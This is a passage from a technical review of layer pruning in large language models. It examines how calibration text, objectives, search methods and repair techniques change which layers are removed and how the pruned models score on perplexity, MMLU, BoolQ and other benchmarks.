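| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME24 | 25, 23, 24, 26, 27, 22, 28, 21, 20, 19 |

One sentence in the paper's appendix describes block influence backwards, as if layers with high values should be pruned. But the formula beside it is the usual one, and according to the original table's heading, the least important layers come first, so the lists can be read as the order in which to remove layers.

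Removing the first 3, 5 or 10 layers on each list gives these overlaps:

| Model | Texts compared | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | PG19 and MATH500 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH500 and AIME24 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| s1.1-7B | PG19 and MATH500 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| s1.1-7B | MATH500 and AIME24 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PG19 and MATH500 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
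| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 and AIME24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

On Qwen3-8B, calibrating on books and on mathematics gives two sets of three layers with no layer in common. This overlap is no better than chance, since about three quarters of random pairs of three-layer sets from 36 layers share none. When ten layers are chosen, the two sets share layers 2, 16, 17, 19, 20 and 21. Much of the same middle region therefore scores low with both texts, but layers 1 to 5 come earlier in the removal order with mathematics. The choice of text matters most here when removing only a few layers.

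On Llama-3.1-8B, calibrating on books and on MATH500 gives the same ten layers in a different order. When only three layers are removed, both sets include layers 25 and 26, but one adds layer 27 and the other adds layer 24. When a quarter of the layers are removed, the overlap between the two sets is 0.78 for Llama-3.1-8B (8 layers), 0.56 for s1.1-7B and 0.38 for Qwen3-8B.

Comparing two samples of books from PG19 would have shown how much of this variation is sampling noise, but Wang and colleagues did not make that comparison. The two mathematics collections, MATH500 and AIME24, are a partial substitute because they contain different problems of a similar kind. On Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, the layer sets chosen with these two collections are much more similar to each other than either is to the set chosen with the books, so the subject or form of the text probably made a real difference. But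 on Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the books with MATH500 changed the set of ten layers less than replacing MATH500 with AIME24 did.

The texts may differ in more than subject. In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 samples from PG19, while the two mathematics collections contain 500 and 30 problems. Mathematics problems are also much shorter than books. Block influence is an average over tokens, so the first few tokens of a passage, which have little or no preceding context, carry more weight when the passages are short. A fairer comparison would use the same number of passages from each source and cut them all to the same length.

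Wang and colleagues suggest that calibration text matters more for specialised models. But both sensitive models are also Qwen models, and Gromov and colleagues had already found that two Qwen models, unlike the others they tested, had small angular distances among some early layers. The sensitivity could therefore come from the model family rather than from reasoning. Running the same comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model from which s1.1-7B was made, would help to separate the two explanations.

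*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* compares sets of layers chosen with different datasets. On a 24-layer Qwen model, Zuo and colleagues chose the seven layers through which fine-tuning had the most effect. The sets for Chinese and English instructions shared six layers, an overlap of 0.75, while the sets for English instructions and programming shared only the model's first three layers, an overlap of 0.27. The average overlap across all pairs of datasets was 0.40, well below the 0.65 to 0.75 they found between draws. However, the models and scores differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of domain.

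### Two papers, one model and no shared layers

The Llama results of Wang and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Lu and colleagues. When 8 layers are to be removed, Wang and colleagues' lists for all three calibration texts give layers between 21 and 29, while every set that Lu and colleagues obtained with block influence lies between layers 2 and 19. Their sets of 8 therefore have no layers in common, even though both papers apply the same formula to versions of the same model.

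Lu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model and very short passages from books. Any of these choices, or a difference in the code, could have caused the shift, but none obviously explains one so large. Other results are closer to those of Wang and colleagues. For example, locality-aware pruning removed layers 10 and 22 to 27 from Llama-3.1-8B, and Men and colleagues found low block influence in the later layers of earlier Llama models.

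The two papers disagree with each other about this model by more than either reports from changing the calibration text. This disagreement also makes the instability in Lu and colleagues' table weaker evidence about block influence in general, because whatever moved their selections to the early layers may also have made those selections less stable.

### Is merging layers steadier than deleting them?

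Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on LaCo, a method by Yang, Cao and Zhao (2024) that merges similar layers. With θ_l for the weights of layer l, merging it with the m layers after it gives

θ_l* = θ_l + Σ (θ_(l+k) − θ_l), summed over k = 1 to m

LaCo merges neighbouring layers whose similarity exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold merges more layers. The merged layer has the first layer's weights plus the difference between each later layer and the first. If a weight is 1.0 in layer l, 1.2 in the next layer and 0.9 in the one after that, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 1.1.

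Wang and colleagues conclude that LaCo is notably more stable than deletion by block influence when the calibration text changes. They compared WikiText-2 with MATH500 and merged up to three layers:

| Model | WikiText-2 | MATH500 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34, 33, 29 | 34, 33, 32 | 0.50 |
| s1.1-7B | 25, 18, 17 | 26, 25, 16 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30, 29, 15 | 30, 29, 26 | 0.50 |

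For the same three models, block influence gave overlaps of 0, 0.50 and 0.50 when pruning three layers. LaCo was therefore steadier on Qwen3-8B, less steady on s1.1-7B and no different on Llama-3.1-8B. The results are similar when fewer layers are pruned. With two layers pruned, LaCo's overlap is 0.33 on every model, and block influence has the same overlap on every model except Qwen3-8B.

When the calibration text changes, LaCo's choices move less far than block influence's on Qwen3-8B but farther on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, LaCo only replaces layer 29 with layer 32, while block influence replaces layers 17, 20 and 21 with layers 1, 2 and 3. On Llama-3.1-8B, LaCo replaces layer 15 with layer 26, and block influence replaces layer 27 with layer 24.

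Pruning only three layers is too few to show how much the chosen set changes with the calibration text. Two sets of three can only have an overlap of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, so changing one layer lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.5. The two methods also started from different general texts. Wang and colleagues used five WikiText-2 samples for LaCo, while the general text for block influence was PG19.

There is also less of a contrast between the methods than their names suggest. When LaCo merges a layer with just one other, m is 1 and the formula becomes

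θ_l* = θ_l + (θ_(l+1) − θ_l) = θ_(l+1)

When LaCo merges a pair of layers, the merged layer has exactly the weights of the second, so the merge is the same as deleting the first. LaCo mixes the weights of several layers only when m is at least 2. Any extra stability at the smallest budget must therefore come from how LaCo chooses layers, not from merging.

### Does a different set make a different model?

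A change in the removal set matters only if it changes how well the pruned model works. In Lu and colleagues' test of block influence, the sets varied a great deal, but accuracy stayed between 40% and 43%, compared with 63% for the intact model. Perplexity varied more, with the highest value 37% above the lowest. Using more text didn't help. The sample of 5 passages gave the best result on both measures, and the sample of 50 gave the worst perplexity. Fine-tuning may have hidden larger differences in performance between the pruned models.

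Sample size also had little effect on accuracy when layers were chosen for LoRA. Zuo and colleagues varied the sample from 10 to 100 inputs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and average accuracy after fine-tuning stayed between 59.4% and 59.9%.

Wang and colleagues infer that methods which delete layers may need calibration text from the field in which the model will work. The lists of selected layers can't establish this on their own. On Qwen3-8B, mathematical text selects layers 1, 2 and 3 first, but Su and colleagues found most of the critical groups in the early layers of other Qwen3 models. Deleting those three layers could therefore damage the model's performance on mathematics more than deleting layers 17, 20 and 21 would. To find out, someone would have to prune the model both ways and compare the results on mathematics problems.

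A set of layers that never changes within one corpus can suit some tasks much better than others. Ma and colleagues selected layers on OK-VQA and used the same selection on six other collections of questions. With 6 of the 32 layers skipped, the largest model kept its original accuracy on average. With 14 skipped, it kept all of its accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception, but only 77% of it on questions about a robot's surroundings. The robot questions might need more layers or different ones, and stable selection on OK-VQA can't show which.

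Calibration text also affects methods that compress individual weights. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2024) studies this effect, but findings about weights are a poor guide to layers. Pruning single weights involves billions of small choices, and a new sample can reverse many of them with little overall effect. Layer pruning involves only a few choices, each affecting about 218 million weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

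One such decision can make a large difference, as the two Taylor sets from Lu and colleagues suggest. They differ only in that one removes layer 29 and the other removes layer 20. The paper gives average accuracies of 36% and 55%, respectively, but the 36% is probably a copying error, because all eight task scores behind it match those of a model with 16 layers removed. The paper's main comparison, which used 10 passages, gives 48%. If that figure belongs to the set that includes layer 29, exchanging one layer raised average accuracy by about 7 points. The whole gain came from two tests of knowledge, MMLU, which rose from 29% to 66%, and its Chinese counterpart, which rose from 25% to 49%.

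## Do different tasks and objectives call for different layers?

In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping one of the removed layers for another appeared to raise the model's scores on knowledge tests and on nothing else. If that effect is real, the best set of layers to remove depends on what the pruned model is for.

Kim, Yun and colleagues distinguish two views of redundancy. On the structural view, redundancy is a fixed property of the trained model, so a single ranking of the layers should serve every purpose. On the functional view, it depends on the objective and the calibration text, which they together call the calibration configuration. For a given configuration, they call a layer functionally redundant if it belongs to the set of layers whose removal does the least damage.

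The functional view can hardly be false under this definition, because damage is always measured on some objective and some text. An experiment can still show how much the best set of layers to prune changes with the objective and text. If it barely changed, an engineer could use one ranking for everything and lose little.

### Three models, seven searches and two objectives

Kim, Yun and colleagues removed 7 or 9 layers from LLaMA3 8B, LLaMA3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, without repair or fine-tuning. They ran seven searches on each model: one-shot, greedy and beam search, a genetic algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, the binary optimisation of Jansen and colleagues, and fast-block-select. Every search used the same objective instead of the score its inventors had used.

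One configuration was perplexity on web pages from C4. The other was a task likelihood margin on Commonsense 170k, a collection of training questions from several commonsense tests. The margin comes from Wee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-based Depth Pruning of Large Language Models*. For a prompt x and an answer y of T tokens, they define

answer loss(x, y) = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_(i−1))

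margin = answer loss of the right answer − answer loss of a wrong answer

A lower margin is better. Unlike perplexity, the margin doesn't measure how well the model predicts the prompt. It depends only on the difference between the losses on the two answers. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 1 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, for a margin of −1. If pruning raises the losses to 8 and 9.5, the margin improves to −1.5, even though the typical token of the right answer becomes about 1,100 times less probable.

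The perplexity configuration mostly removed runs of neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the model. The margin configuration removed layers that were more spread out, and which layers it removed varied more with the search.

### Large changes in perplexity, small changes in accuracy

The table gives the lowest and highest perplexity among the seven searches, averaged over WikiText-2, C4 and LAMBADA (passages from novels). The intact models average 10.2, 10.3 and 15.6.

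| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by perplexity | Chosen by margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 7 | 19.4 to 22.6 | 24.8 to 278 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 9 | 25.8 to 46.3 | 80.3 to 509 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 7 | 19.6 to 21.0 | 166 to 1,370 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 9 | 25.5 to 49.9 | 1,006 to 9,507 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 22.9 to 53.4 | 162 to 11,033 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 27.6 to 120 | 61.3 to 54,071 |

Kim, Yun and colleagues describe the effect of the configuration on perplexity as one to three orders of magnitude. The largest effect was on Qwen3 with 9 layers removed by one-shot selection, where perplexity rose from 32 to 54,071. The gap was much smaller on LLaMA3. With 7 layers removed in one shot, perplexity was 19 under one configuration and 41 under the other.

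As expected, models selected for perplexity have better perplexity. The last column shows that when the margin was the objective, changing only the search changed perplexity by a factor of nearly 900 on Qwen3 with 9 layers removed. Optimizing the margin does not protect ordinary text prediction, so sets that do well on the margin can have very different perplexities.

Accuracy changed much less. Kim, Yun and colleagues tested the pruned models on six sets of commonsense and reading questions. Changing the configuration shifted average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search shifted it by up to 7.5. Over all 42 combinations of model, budget and search, choosing layers by the margin instead of perplexity raised average accuracy by only 1.0 point, even though the margin's calibration questions resembled the test questions.

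Even that small advantage came from BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage. BoolQ accuracy was 10.6 points higher on average under the margin, while accuracy on the other five tests was 0.9 points lower. BoolQ also accounts for the 5.8-point shift, which occurred on Qwen3 with 9 layers removed greedily. In that case, BoolQ accuracy was 85.6% under the margin and 44.9% under perplexity, while the other five tests averaged 55.0% under the margin and 56.2% under perplexity.

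BoolQ scores can be misleading for pruned models. About 62% of the answers are yes, so a model scores 62% by always answering yes and 38% by always answering no. Su and colleagues leave BoolQ out of their averages because pruning can shift a model's bias towards yes or no and move the score by 20 points or more. A score of 85.6% is far above the 62% that a constant answer could reach, so the margin did preserve some real ability to answer the questions on Qwen3. The 44.9% may come largely from a bias towards no.

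Kim, Yun and colleagues also checked whether the searches that did better on perplexity did better on accuracy. Among searches that optimized the margin, they did in all six combinations of model and budget, with a median rank correlation of 0.55. Among searches that optimized perplexity, the median was −0.27. Each correlation has only seven points, some of which are duplicates because two searches found the same set. The difference may also come from how widely the perplexities in the table vary. Perplexity can be used to identify a badly broken model, but it is little help in choosing which of several models with perplexities around 20 is best at answering questions.

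### Do the searches agree?

The next table shows the average overlap between the sets that different searches chose under the same configuration. Random sets would overlap by 0.11 to 0.16.

| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 8B | 7 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 9 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 7 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
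| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 0.39 | 0.55 |

Under perplexity, the average is 0.63 on the two LLaMA models, so two searches removing 7 layers typically shared 5 or 6 of them. On Qwen3 it is 0.36, or about 4 shared layers out of 7. At the smaller budget, the seven searches removed 19 different layers of Qwen3 in total, and no layer appeared in all seven sets.

Kim, Yun and colleagues conclude that searches converge under a fixed configuration, and converge more under perplexity than under the margin. On Qwen3, however, the searches agree more under the margin at both budgets. A single outlier can't explain this. The most likely outlier is binary optimisation, since its Qwen3 models had by far the highest perplexity. But even if its overlap with every other search were as low as that of the worst-matched pair, the other six searches would overlap under perplexity by an average of only 0.47 and 0.52 at the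 two budgets, still below the figures for the margin.

The seven searches are also not fully independent. The genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimisation both start from measurements of the damage done by removing each layer alone, which one-shot selection also uses. Under the margin, one-shot selection and fast-block-select gave identical results on every model and budget. Kim, Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controls with random starting points and used one random seed throughout.

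A more serious gap is that the overlap figures, 0.63 and 0.36, compare only searches under the same configuration. The evidence that different configurations choose different layers is a diagram of the removed layers, and no figure is given for the overlap between the perplexity sets and the margin sets. That figure is badly needed on Qwen3, where two searches with the same objective share about half their layers, so differences between the perplexity and margin sets could come from variation between searches rather than from the objective.

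### Is it the objective or the text?

Kim, Yun and colleagues changed the objective and the text together, so we can't tell from their results which of the two matters. An earlier version of their paper, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, attributes the effect to the objective, though it says only that the objective "may play a larger role" than the search. The later version attributes the effect to the configuration as a whole.

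Hinostroza and colleagues tested the missing combinations on LLaMA-3-8B. Compared with scoring layers by perplexity on web pages, switching the text to a mixture of the tests' training questions lowered average accuracy by 5.6 points, and switching the objective to accuracy lowered it by 2.5 points, but making both changes raised it by 12.4 points. The effects of the objective and the text therefore can't be measured separately and added together. An accuracy score needs questions with right answers that resemble the final task, while task questions are of little use to a perplexity score because it mostly measures how well the model predicts the wording of the question.

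Wee and colleagues found smaller effects from changing the data and the objective, but these did add up. They removed 7 layers from LLaMA-3.1 8B and tested it on six sets of questions. Greedy selection by perplexity on Wikipedia text gave 57.2% accuracy. Choosing layers for each task by perplexity on its own data raised this to 59.3%, and replacing perplexity with the answer loss on the same data raised it to 61.0%. Perplexity may have done better here than in the mixture because each task had its own set of layers. Hinostroza and colleagues also saw a gain of about 2 points when they measured perplexity on each task's own data instead of web pages.

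### Does a better search really add so little?

Kim, Yun and colleagues found that wider searches gained little over one-shot selection. When they removed 7 layers from LLaMA3 8B using the margin, accuracy was 58.0% with one-shot selection, 60.7% with greedy selection and 60.9% with Bayesian optimisation. Beam search, the slowest of the seven methods, did slightly worse than greedy selection. But in the exhaustive study by Su and colleagues, one-shot selection gave a perplexity 33% above the best possible on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma-3-4B.

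Much of the conflict disappears when similar models are compared. On prediction of C4 text, the searches' objective, one-shot selection was within 1% of the best search on both LLaMA models with 7 layers removed, and within 7% with 9 removed. On Qwen3 8B it was 12% worse than the best search with 7 removed and 25% worse with 9. The 25% is close to the 33% on the smaller Qwen3 model, from which Su and colleagues removed a slightly larger share of the layers. The 581% is for Gemma, which Kim, Yun and colleagues didn't test. Interactions between layers were also weaker in Llama than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma, which leaves less room for a search to improve on one-shot selection.

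Other differences in design probably contribute. Su and colleagues removed layers in adjacent pairs, so one bad choice removes two layers. They measured perplexity on short Wikipedia passages and compared one-shot selection with the exact optimum. Kim, Yun and colleagues could compare it only with the best of their other searches. This difference is unlikely to explain much, since greedy selection found the exact optimum for most of the budgets Su and colleagues checked.

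Layer sets that perform almost equally on the calibration text can also perform very differently on other text. On LLaMA3.1 8B with 9 layers removed, greedy selection and beam search reached 21.7 and 21.3 on C4, but 93.3 and 37.4 on LAMBADA. Neither search used LAMBADA, so which set did better there was a matter of luck.

Rescoring after each removal helped the accuracy score on Mistral-7B, as it had on LLaMA-3-8B. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Mistral-7B's layers using MathInstruct, a collection of math problems with worked solutions, accuracy was 0.22 with one-shot selection and 0.44 with greedy selection. Whether a wider search is worth the extra computation therefore depends on the model and the objective, and a finding from two closely related LLaMA models under perplexity may not hold for others.

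### Layers that matter for one task and not for another

Removing a single layer avoids the complications of search. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 14 from OLMo, accuracy fell by about 41% on MathInstruct and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. The layers' block influence scores were nearly the same on every dataset, so they did not reflect these differences.

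Accuracy on these two datasets is how often the model correctly predicts the last token of a passage, not the share of problems it can solve, so a few formatting patterns could affect the 41% change. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation, because in a separate check on LLaMA-3-8B, the split between important and unimportant layers was about the same with 500 examples as with 3,000.

*TELL-TALE* (2025) reports similar gains on mathematics from deleting one to three layers, including layer 3 in a LLaMA model and layers 6 and 22 in Mistral. Removing early layers reduced accuracy on commonsense questions to almost zero, yet removing LLaMA's layer 3 improved results on GSM8K-Hard, a difficult set of school mathematics problems. Related tasks tended to depend on similar regions of the model. *TAPIOCA* (2026) suggests why a layer might do harm, arguing that it can preserve or distort what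 earlier layers have represented, depending on how the input differs from the training data. The paper tests this idea on small models trained from scratch on regression problems.

Whether a layer seems harmful can also depend on which other layers are present. After Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 23 from Mistral, several other layers that had seemed harmful on MathInstruct became neutral or useful, and layer 17 later became highly important. A layer that is harmful for mathematics in the original model may therefore no longer be harmful after the first deletion.

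Results from one model are a poor guide to which layers matter in another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that shallow layers matter most for likelihood and retrieval, and middle and deep layers for reasoning and generation, but it also finds that the pattern varies strongly with the model and the metric. Shrestha and colleagues found that the layers whose removal sharply reduced mathematics and programming performance were in different places in Qwen and Mistral. They could also remove some early layers from their Qwen model and some deeper layers from their Llama model with little effect.

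### Calibrating on one test and using another

Differences between tasks would matter less if one task's questions could stand in for another's. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B using the accuracy score on one test's training questions, then tried the pruned model on all eight tests. The table shows some of the results:

| Calibrated on | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | BoolQ | MMLU | Average of eight |
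|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 75.0% | 73.6% | 66.9% | 44.8% | 63.2% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 62.5% | 71.5% | 65.8% | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 70.2% | 68.5% | 48.6% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| BoolQ (yes/no) | 67.0% | 68.0% | 84.1% | 35.1% | 59.8% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.5% | 63.1% | 75.3% | 63.0% | 60.0% |
| Web pages from C4 | 56.5% | 60.2% | 53.4% | 28.5% | 50.2% |
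| Intact model | 81.0% | 78.9% | 82.0% | 65.1% | 70.0% |

Layers chosen with ARC-Easy questions work surprisingly well for most of the other tests. They did better on HellaSwag than layers chosen with HellaSwag's own questions, which suggests that not every task has its own distinct set of necessary layers. The greedy search doesn't guarantee the best set even for the questions it uses, so searching with a different task can find a better one.

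BoolQ and MMLU differ from the other tests because calibrating on another test's questions did not preserve accuracy on either of them well. Calibrating on PIQA left MMLU accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing. MMLU covers many subjects, so it plausibly needs layers that commonsense questions don't exercise. Hinostroza and colleagues suggest that BoolQ's yes/no format makes it sensitive to pruning, which fits the warning from Su and colleagues.

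When Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to remove by accuracy on HellaSwag, LLaMA-3-8B still answered more than 75% of the questions correctly with 22% of its layers gone. Gromov and colleagues had removed layers by similarity and seen HellaSwag accuracy fall immediately, which they took as a sign that such tasks need the model's full depth. But a fall in accuracy after pruning can also come from a poor choice of layers for the task.

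### Choosing layers for each prompt

Wee and colleagues took sets of layers that greedy selection by perplexity had chosen to prune from LLaMA-3.1 8B, and removed layer 29 instead of layer 30. BoolQ accuracy fell from 62.2% to 38.0% in one case and from 62.5% to 37.9% in another, while accuracy on PIQA and WinoGrande stayed about the same or rose slightly. They suggest that layer 30 may hold more of the knowledge needed for BoolQ.

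The scores almost exactly match those for always answering yes and always answering no. Both models had probably lost most of their ability to answer these questions, and the swap changed their default answer. The difference between the two removal sets is real, but it is weak evidence about where a model stores knowledge.

Their method, PuDDing, chooses the removal set after seeing the user's prompt. It works in three steps:

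1. Before the model is in use, a greedy search finds ten removal sets. It uses 128 training questions from each of five tests and two objectives, the answer loss and the margin.
2. A router learns to predict, from the prompt alone, the answer loss that each of the ten sets would give. The router is a version of BERT, an older language model with about 110 million parameters.
3. For each new prompt, the device loads every layer except those in the set with the lowest predicted loss.

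With 7 of 32 layers removed, PuDDing averaged 61.9% on six tests, against 57.2% for a single set chosen greedily by perplexity on Wikipedia text. Fixed sets chosen for each task by the answer loss reached 61.0%, so most of the gain came from using task data and a task objective. With the router, however, users don't have to specify each prompt's task in advance. With only 3 layers removed, the gap between PuDDing and the single perplexity-based set was under 1 point.

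Running a greedy search on each prompt scored 52.6%, worse than one fixed set, presumably because one prompt is too little text for scoring layers. The router takes only 4 to 8 milliseconds, and the pruned model generates text about 1.2 times as fast as the full one. But the device must keep all the layers in storage and may have to load different ones when the subject changes.

Wee and colleagues trained their router without BoolQ, and their method scored 62.0% on it. Always answering yes would score about the same, so this result can't support their claim that the method works on unfamiliar tasks. Its average of 33.6% on five MMLU subjects is better evidence, since greedy selection by perplexity scored 23.3%, although the intact model reached 52.7%.

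The router's choices suggest that the structural and functional views are each partly right. It removed layers 20, 26 and 27 more than 80% of the time on every task, and almost never removed layers 1 to 3 or 5 to 8. But it removed layer 4 for over 80% of the ARC questions and under 40% of those from PIQA and WinoGrande, where it removed layers 9 and 10 more often. The router chose among only ten sets of layers, all derived from commonsense and science questions, so a wider range of tasks might leave fewer layers that are always safe to remove.

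### When good perplexity hides a loss of knowledge

Su and colleagues show that perplexity can be a very poor guide to which layers to remove when the task tests knowledge. They ran the same greedy search with three objectives: loss on Wikipedia text, loss on the right choice in five commonsense and science tests, and loss on the right answer letter in 285 MMLU validation questions. The table gives accuracy on separate MMLU test questions and includes the result for layers chosen by block influence. All the models have a linear repair in place of the removed layers.

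| Model (intact) | Removed | Block influence | Wikipedia text | Five tests | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (60.6%) | 8 of 34 | 24.1% | 25.4% | 36.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (68.4%) | 8 of 32 | 67.1% | 27.0% | 48.4% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (68.4%) | 12 of 32 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-14B (80.8%) | 10 of 40 | 68.4% | 24.7% | 37.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-14B (80.8%) | 15 of 40 | 24.6% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 53.3% |

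Removing the 8 Llama layers chosen by a search on Wikipedia text gave a perplexity of 22.6, much better than the 39.4 from removing the 8 chosen by block influence. But MMLU accuracy fell to near chance, while removing the layers chosen by block influence preserved almost all of the original accuracy. The search on Wikipedia text had removed middle layers that are needed for MMLU but hardly affect the prediction of running text. The same search removed deep layers instead when it was run on MMLU questions.

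When Su and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Llama and Qwen3-14B, using the sets chosen on Wikipedia text, the models lost the ability to choose the right answer on a multiple-choice test but still answered with a letter. They put 80% to 93% of their probability on the four letters, and no model gave the same letter for more than 56% of the questions.

The MMLU objective gave the best MMLU score in seven of eight settings, but the sets chosen with it gave 1.7 to 4.9 times the perplexity of the sets chosen on Wikipedia text. On Qwen3-14B, it also lowered scores on the commonsense and science tests by 3 to 10 points. The objective and the text again changed together, so these results don't separate their effects.

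Perplexity is a better guide to the commonsense and science tests. Without repair, the set with the lowest perplexity was also the most accurate, or within one standard error of it, in 10 of the 14 cases that Su and colleagues checked exhaustively. In the other four, another set was 2 to 7 points more accurate. A task objective also carries over between these tests. Leaving ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande out of the objective made no difference to average accuracy on those two tests for Llama, but lowered it by about 2 points for Qwen3-14B with 10 layers removed.

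### Searching for several abilities at once

If each objective protects the ability it measures, pruning a general-purpose model requires several objectives. In *SliMOO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), removing a quarter of Llama-3.1-70B's layers by block influence alone lowered MMLU accuracy only from 78.5% to 77.8%. Accuracy fell much further on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, from 80.8% to 12.7%, and on the programming problems in HumanEval, from 51.8% to 18.3%.

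Their method keeps four losses separate, one each for language, mathematics, code and knowledge. For a removal set S and a domain t, the loss is

f_t(S) = average of KL(intact‖pruned) on domain t / average entropy of the intact model on domain t

Entropy measures how uncertain the intact model's predictions are. Dividing the losses by it makes those on code and ordinary prose more comparable, since code is usually more predictable.

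The method first removes each layer alone and records the effect on all four losses. In Llama-3.1-70B, the feed-forward part of layer 8 mattered for every domain, while that of layer 40 mattered mainly for code. An evolutionary search then uses these scores to generate sets of layers to remove. It discards a set if another is at least as good on every loss and better on at least one. Suppose three sets have losses of (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.6) on mathematics and code. The search drops the third, which is worst on both, and keeps the other two because the first is best on mathematics and the second is best on code. Finally, it picks one of the remaining sets, favouring one that covers trade-offs the others don't.

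To see what each loss contributes, Li and colleagues also ran searches with a single loss. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B with 20 of its 80 layers removed. The Language column gives average perplexity, and the other columns give average scores on two mathematics tests, two programming tests, and seven knowledge and commonsense tests.

| Search objective | Language | Mathematics | Code | Knowledge |
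|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5.7 | 52.5% | 58.3% | 72.3% |
| Language only | 9.9 | 24.3% | 35.0% | 64.6% |
| Mathematics only | 10.8 | 36.1% | 34.9% | 66.4% |
| Code only | 9.9 | 30.9% | 38.6% | 65.7% |
| Knowledge only | 11.4 | 25.5% | 27.2% | 67.5% |
| One loss on mixed text | 11.4 | 27.9% | 35.6% | 66.1% |
| Four separate losses | 9.9 | 34.4% | 39.1% | 66.9% |

These searches all measure divergence from the intact model, so the main difference between the single-domain rows is the text. This comparison therefore tests the text's effect better than the one by Kim, Yun and colleagues. Each domain's own text gave the best result of the four in that domain. Mathematics and code scores each varied by nearly 12 points, while knowledge scores varied by less than 3. Using four separate losses gave better results than mixing the text in every column.

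Some of these differences could be less stable than they look. In further tests, three random seeds gave the same set of layers, as did halving the text to 32,000 tokens per domain. But when Li and colleagues gave code half the total text and divided the rest equally among the other domains, the mathematics score fell from 34.4% to 18.3%. Mathematics still had about 44,000 tokens, more than in the run that had reproduced the original set. Each loss is an average, so the extra code should make the code loss more precise without giving it more weight.

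Li and colleagues treat the proportions as a way to steer the search towards a preferred ability. The mathematics result doesn't fit this view well, since a search on code alone had kept 30.9%. More likely, several sets had almost the same losses, and a small change in the text led the search to one that happened to be much worse at mathematics.

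## Does the best set change if the pruned model is repaired or retrained?

Most methods described so far score a model with some layers removed and no other changes. Engineers often correct the pruned model afterwards, either with a repair that takes seconds or minutes to fit or with fine-tuning, which pruning researchers call healing. A set of removed layers that looks poor before the correction can be the best one after it.

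### Fitting a matrix in place of the missing layers

Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *ReplaceMe*, fill the gap left by a run of consecutive layers with a single matrix. Take the last layer kept before the gap. Its attention part leaves a vector y in the residual stream, and its feed-forward part adds m, so the layer's output is y + m. In the intact model, the layers now missing would have turned y + m into another vector, z. The repair finds the matrix T that brings y + mT as close to z as possible:

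1. Run the intact model on the calibration text and record y, m and z for every token.
2. Stack these vectors as the rows of three tables, Y, M and Z, and solve the least-squares problem: T = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ (Z − Y).
3. Delete the layers and multiply T into the weights of the kept layer.

The last step doesn't make the model larger. The feed-forward part ends by multiplying a vector u by a matrix W, which gives m = uW. Then mT = u(WT), so the engineer stores WT in place of W.

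To illustrate the fit with single numbers instead of vectors, suppose one token has y = 1, m = 2 and z = 6, and another has y = 2, m = 1 and z = 4. The fit gives T = (2 × 5 + 1 × 2) / (2² + 1²) = 2.4. The next layer then receives 5.8 and 4.4, close to the 6 and 4 it received in training. Without repair, it would receive 3 for both tokens.

A matrix is much simpler than several layers, and it works on each token separately, so it can't gather information from earlier tokens as attention does. Even so, with a quarter of the layers removed from Llama 3 8B Instruct, repairing the model with a matrix cut perplexity on LAMBADA's passages from novels from 2,217 to 20.2 and raised average accuracy on six tests from 58% to 63%. The intact model averaged 70%.

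How well the repair works depends on the calibration text. Shopkhoev and colleagues got 62% accuracy with 8,000 instruction conversations but only 56% with web pages, which is lower than without any repair. They also used the same text to choose which layers to prune, so some of this difference may come from that choice.

### Smaller and larger corrections

*Prune & Comp* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects only the size of the stream. Every layer measured in two Llama models enlarged the stream, one early layer by more than 70%, so deleting a layer leaves it too small. The correction is to multiply the stream by α, the average ratio of the deleted layer's output size to its input size. Doing this directly would add work when the model runs, so the method instead multiplies the token embeddings and the last matrix of every earlier attention and feed-forward part by α. This works because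 each part normalises its input, so it computes the same update from a larger stream.

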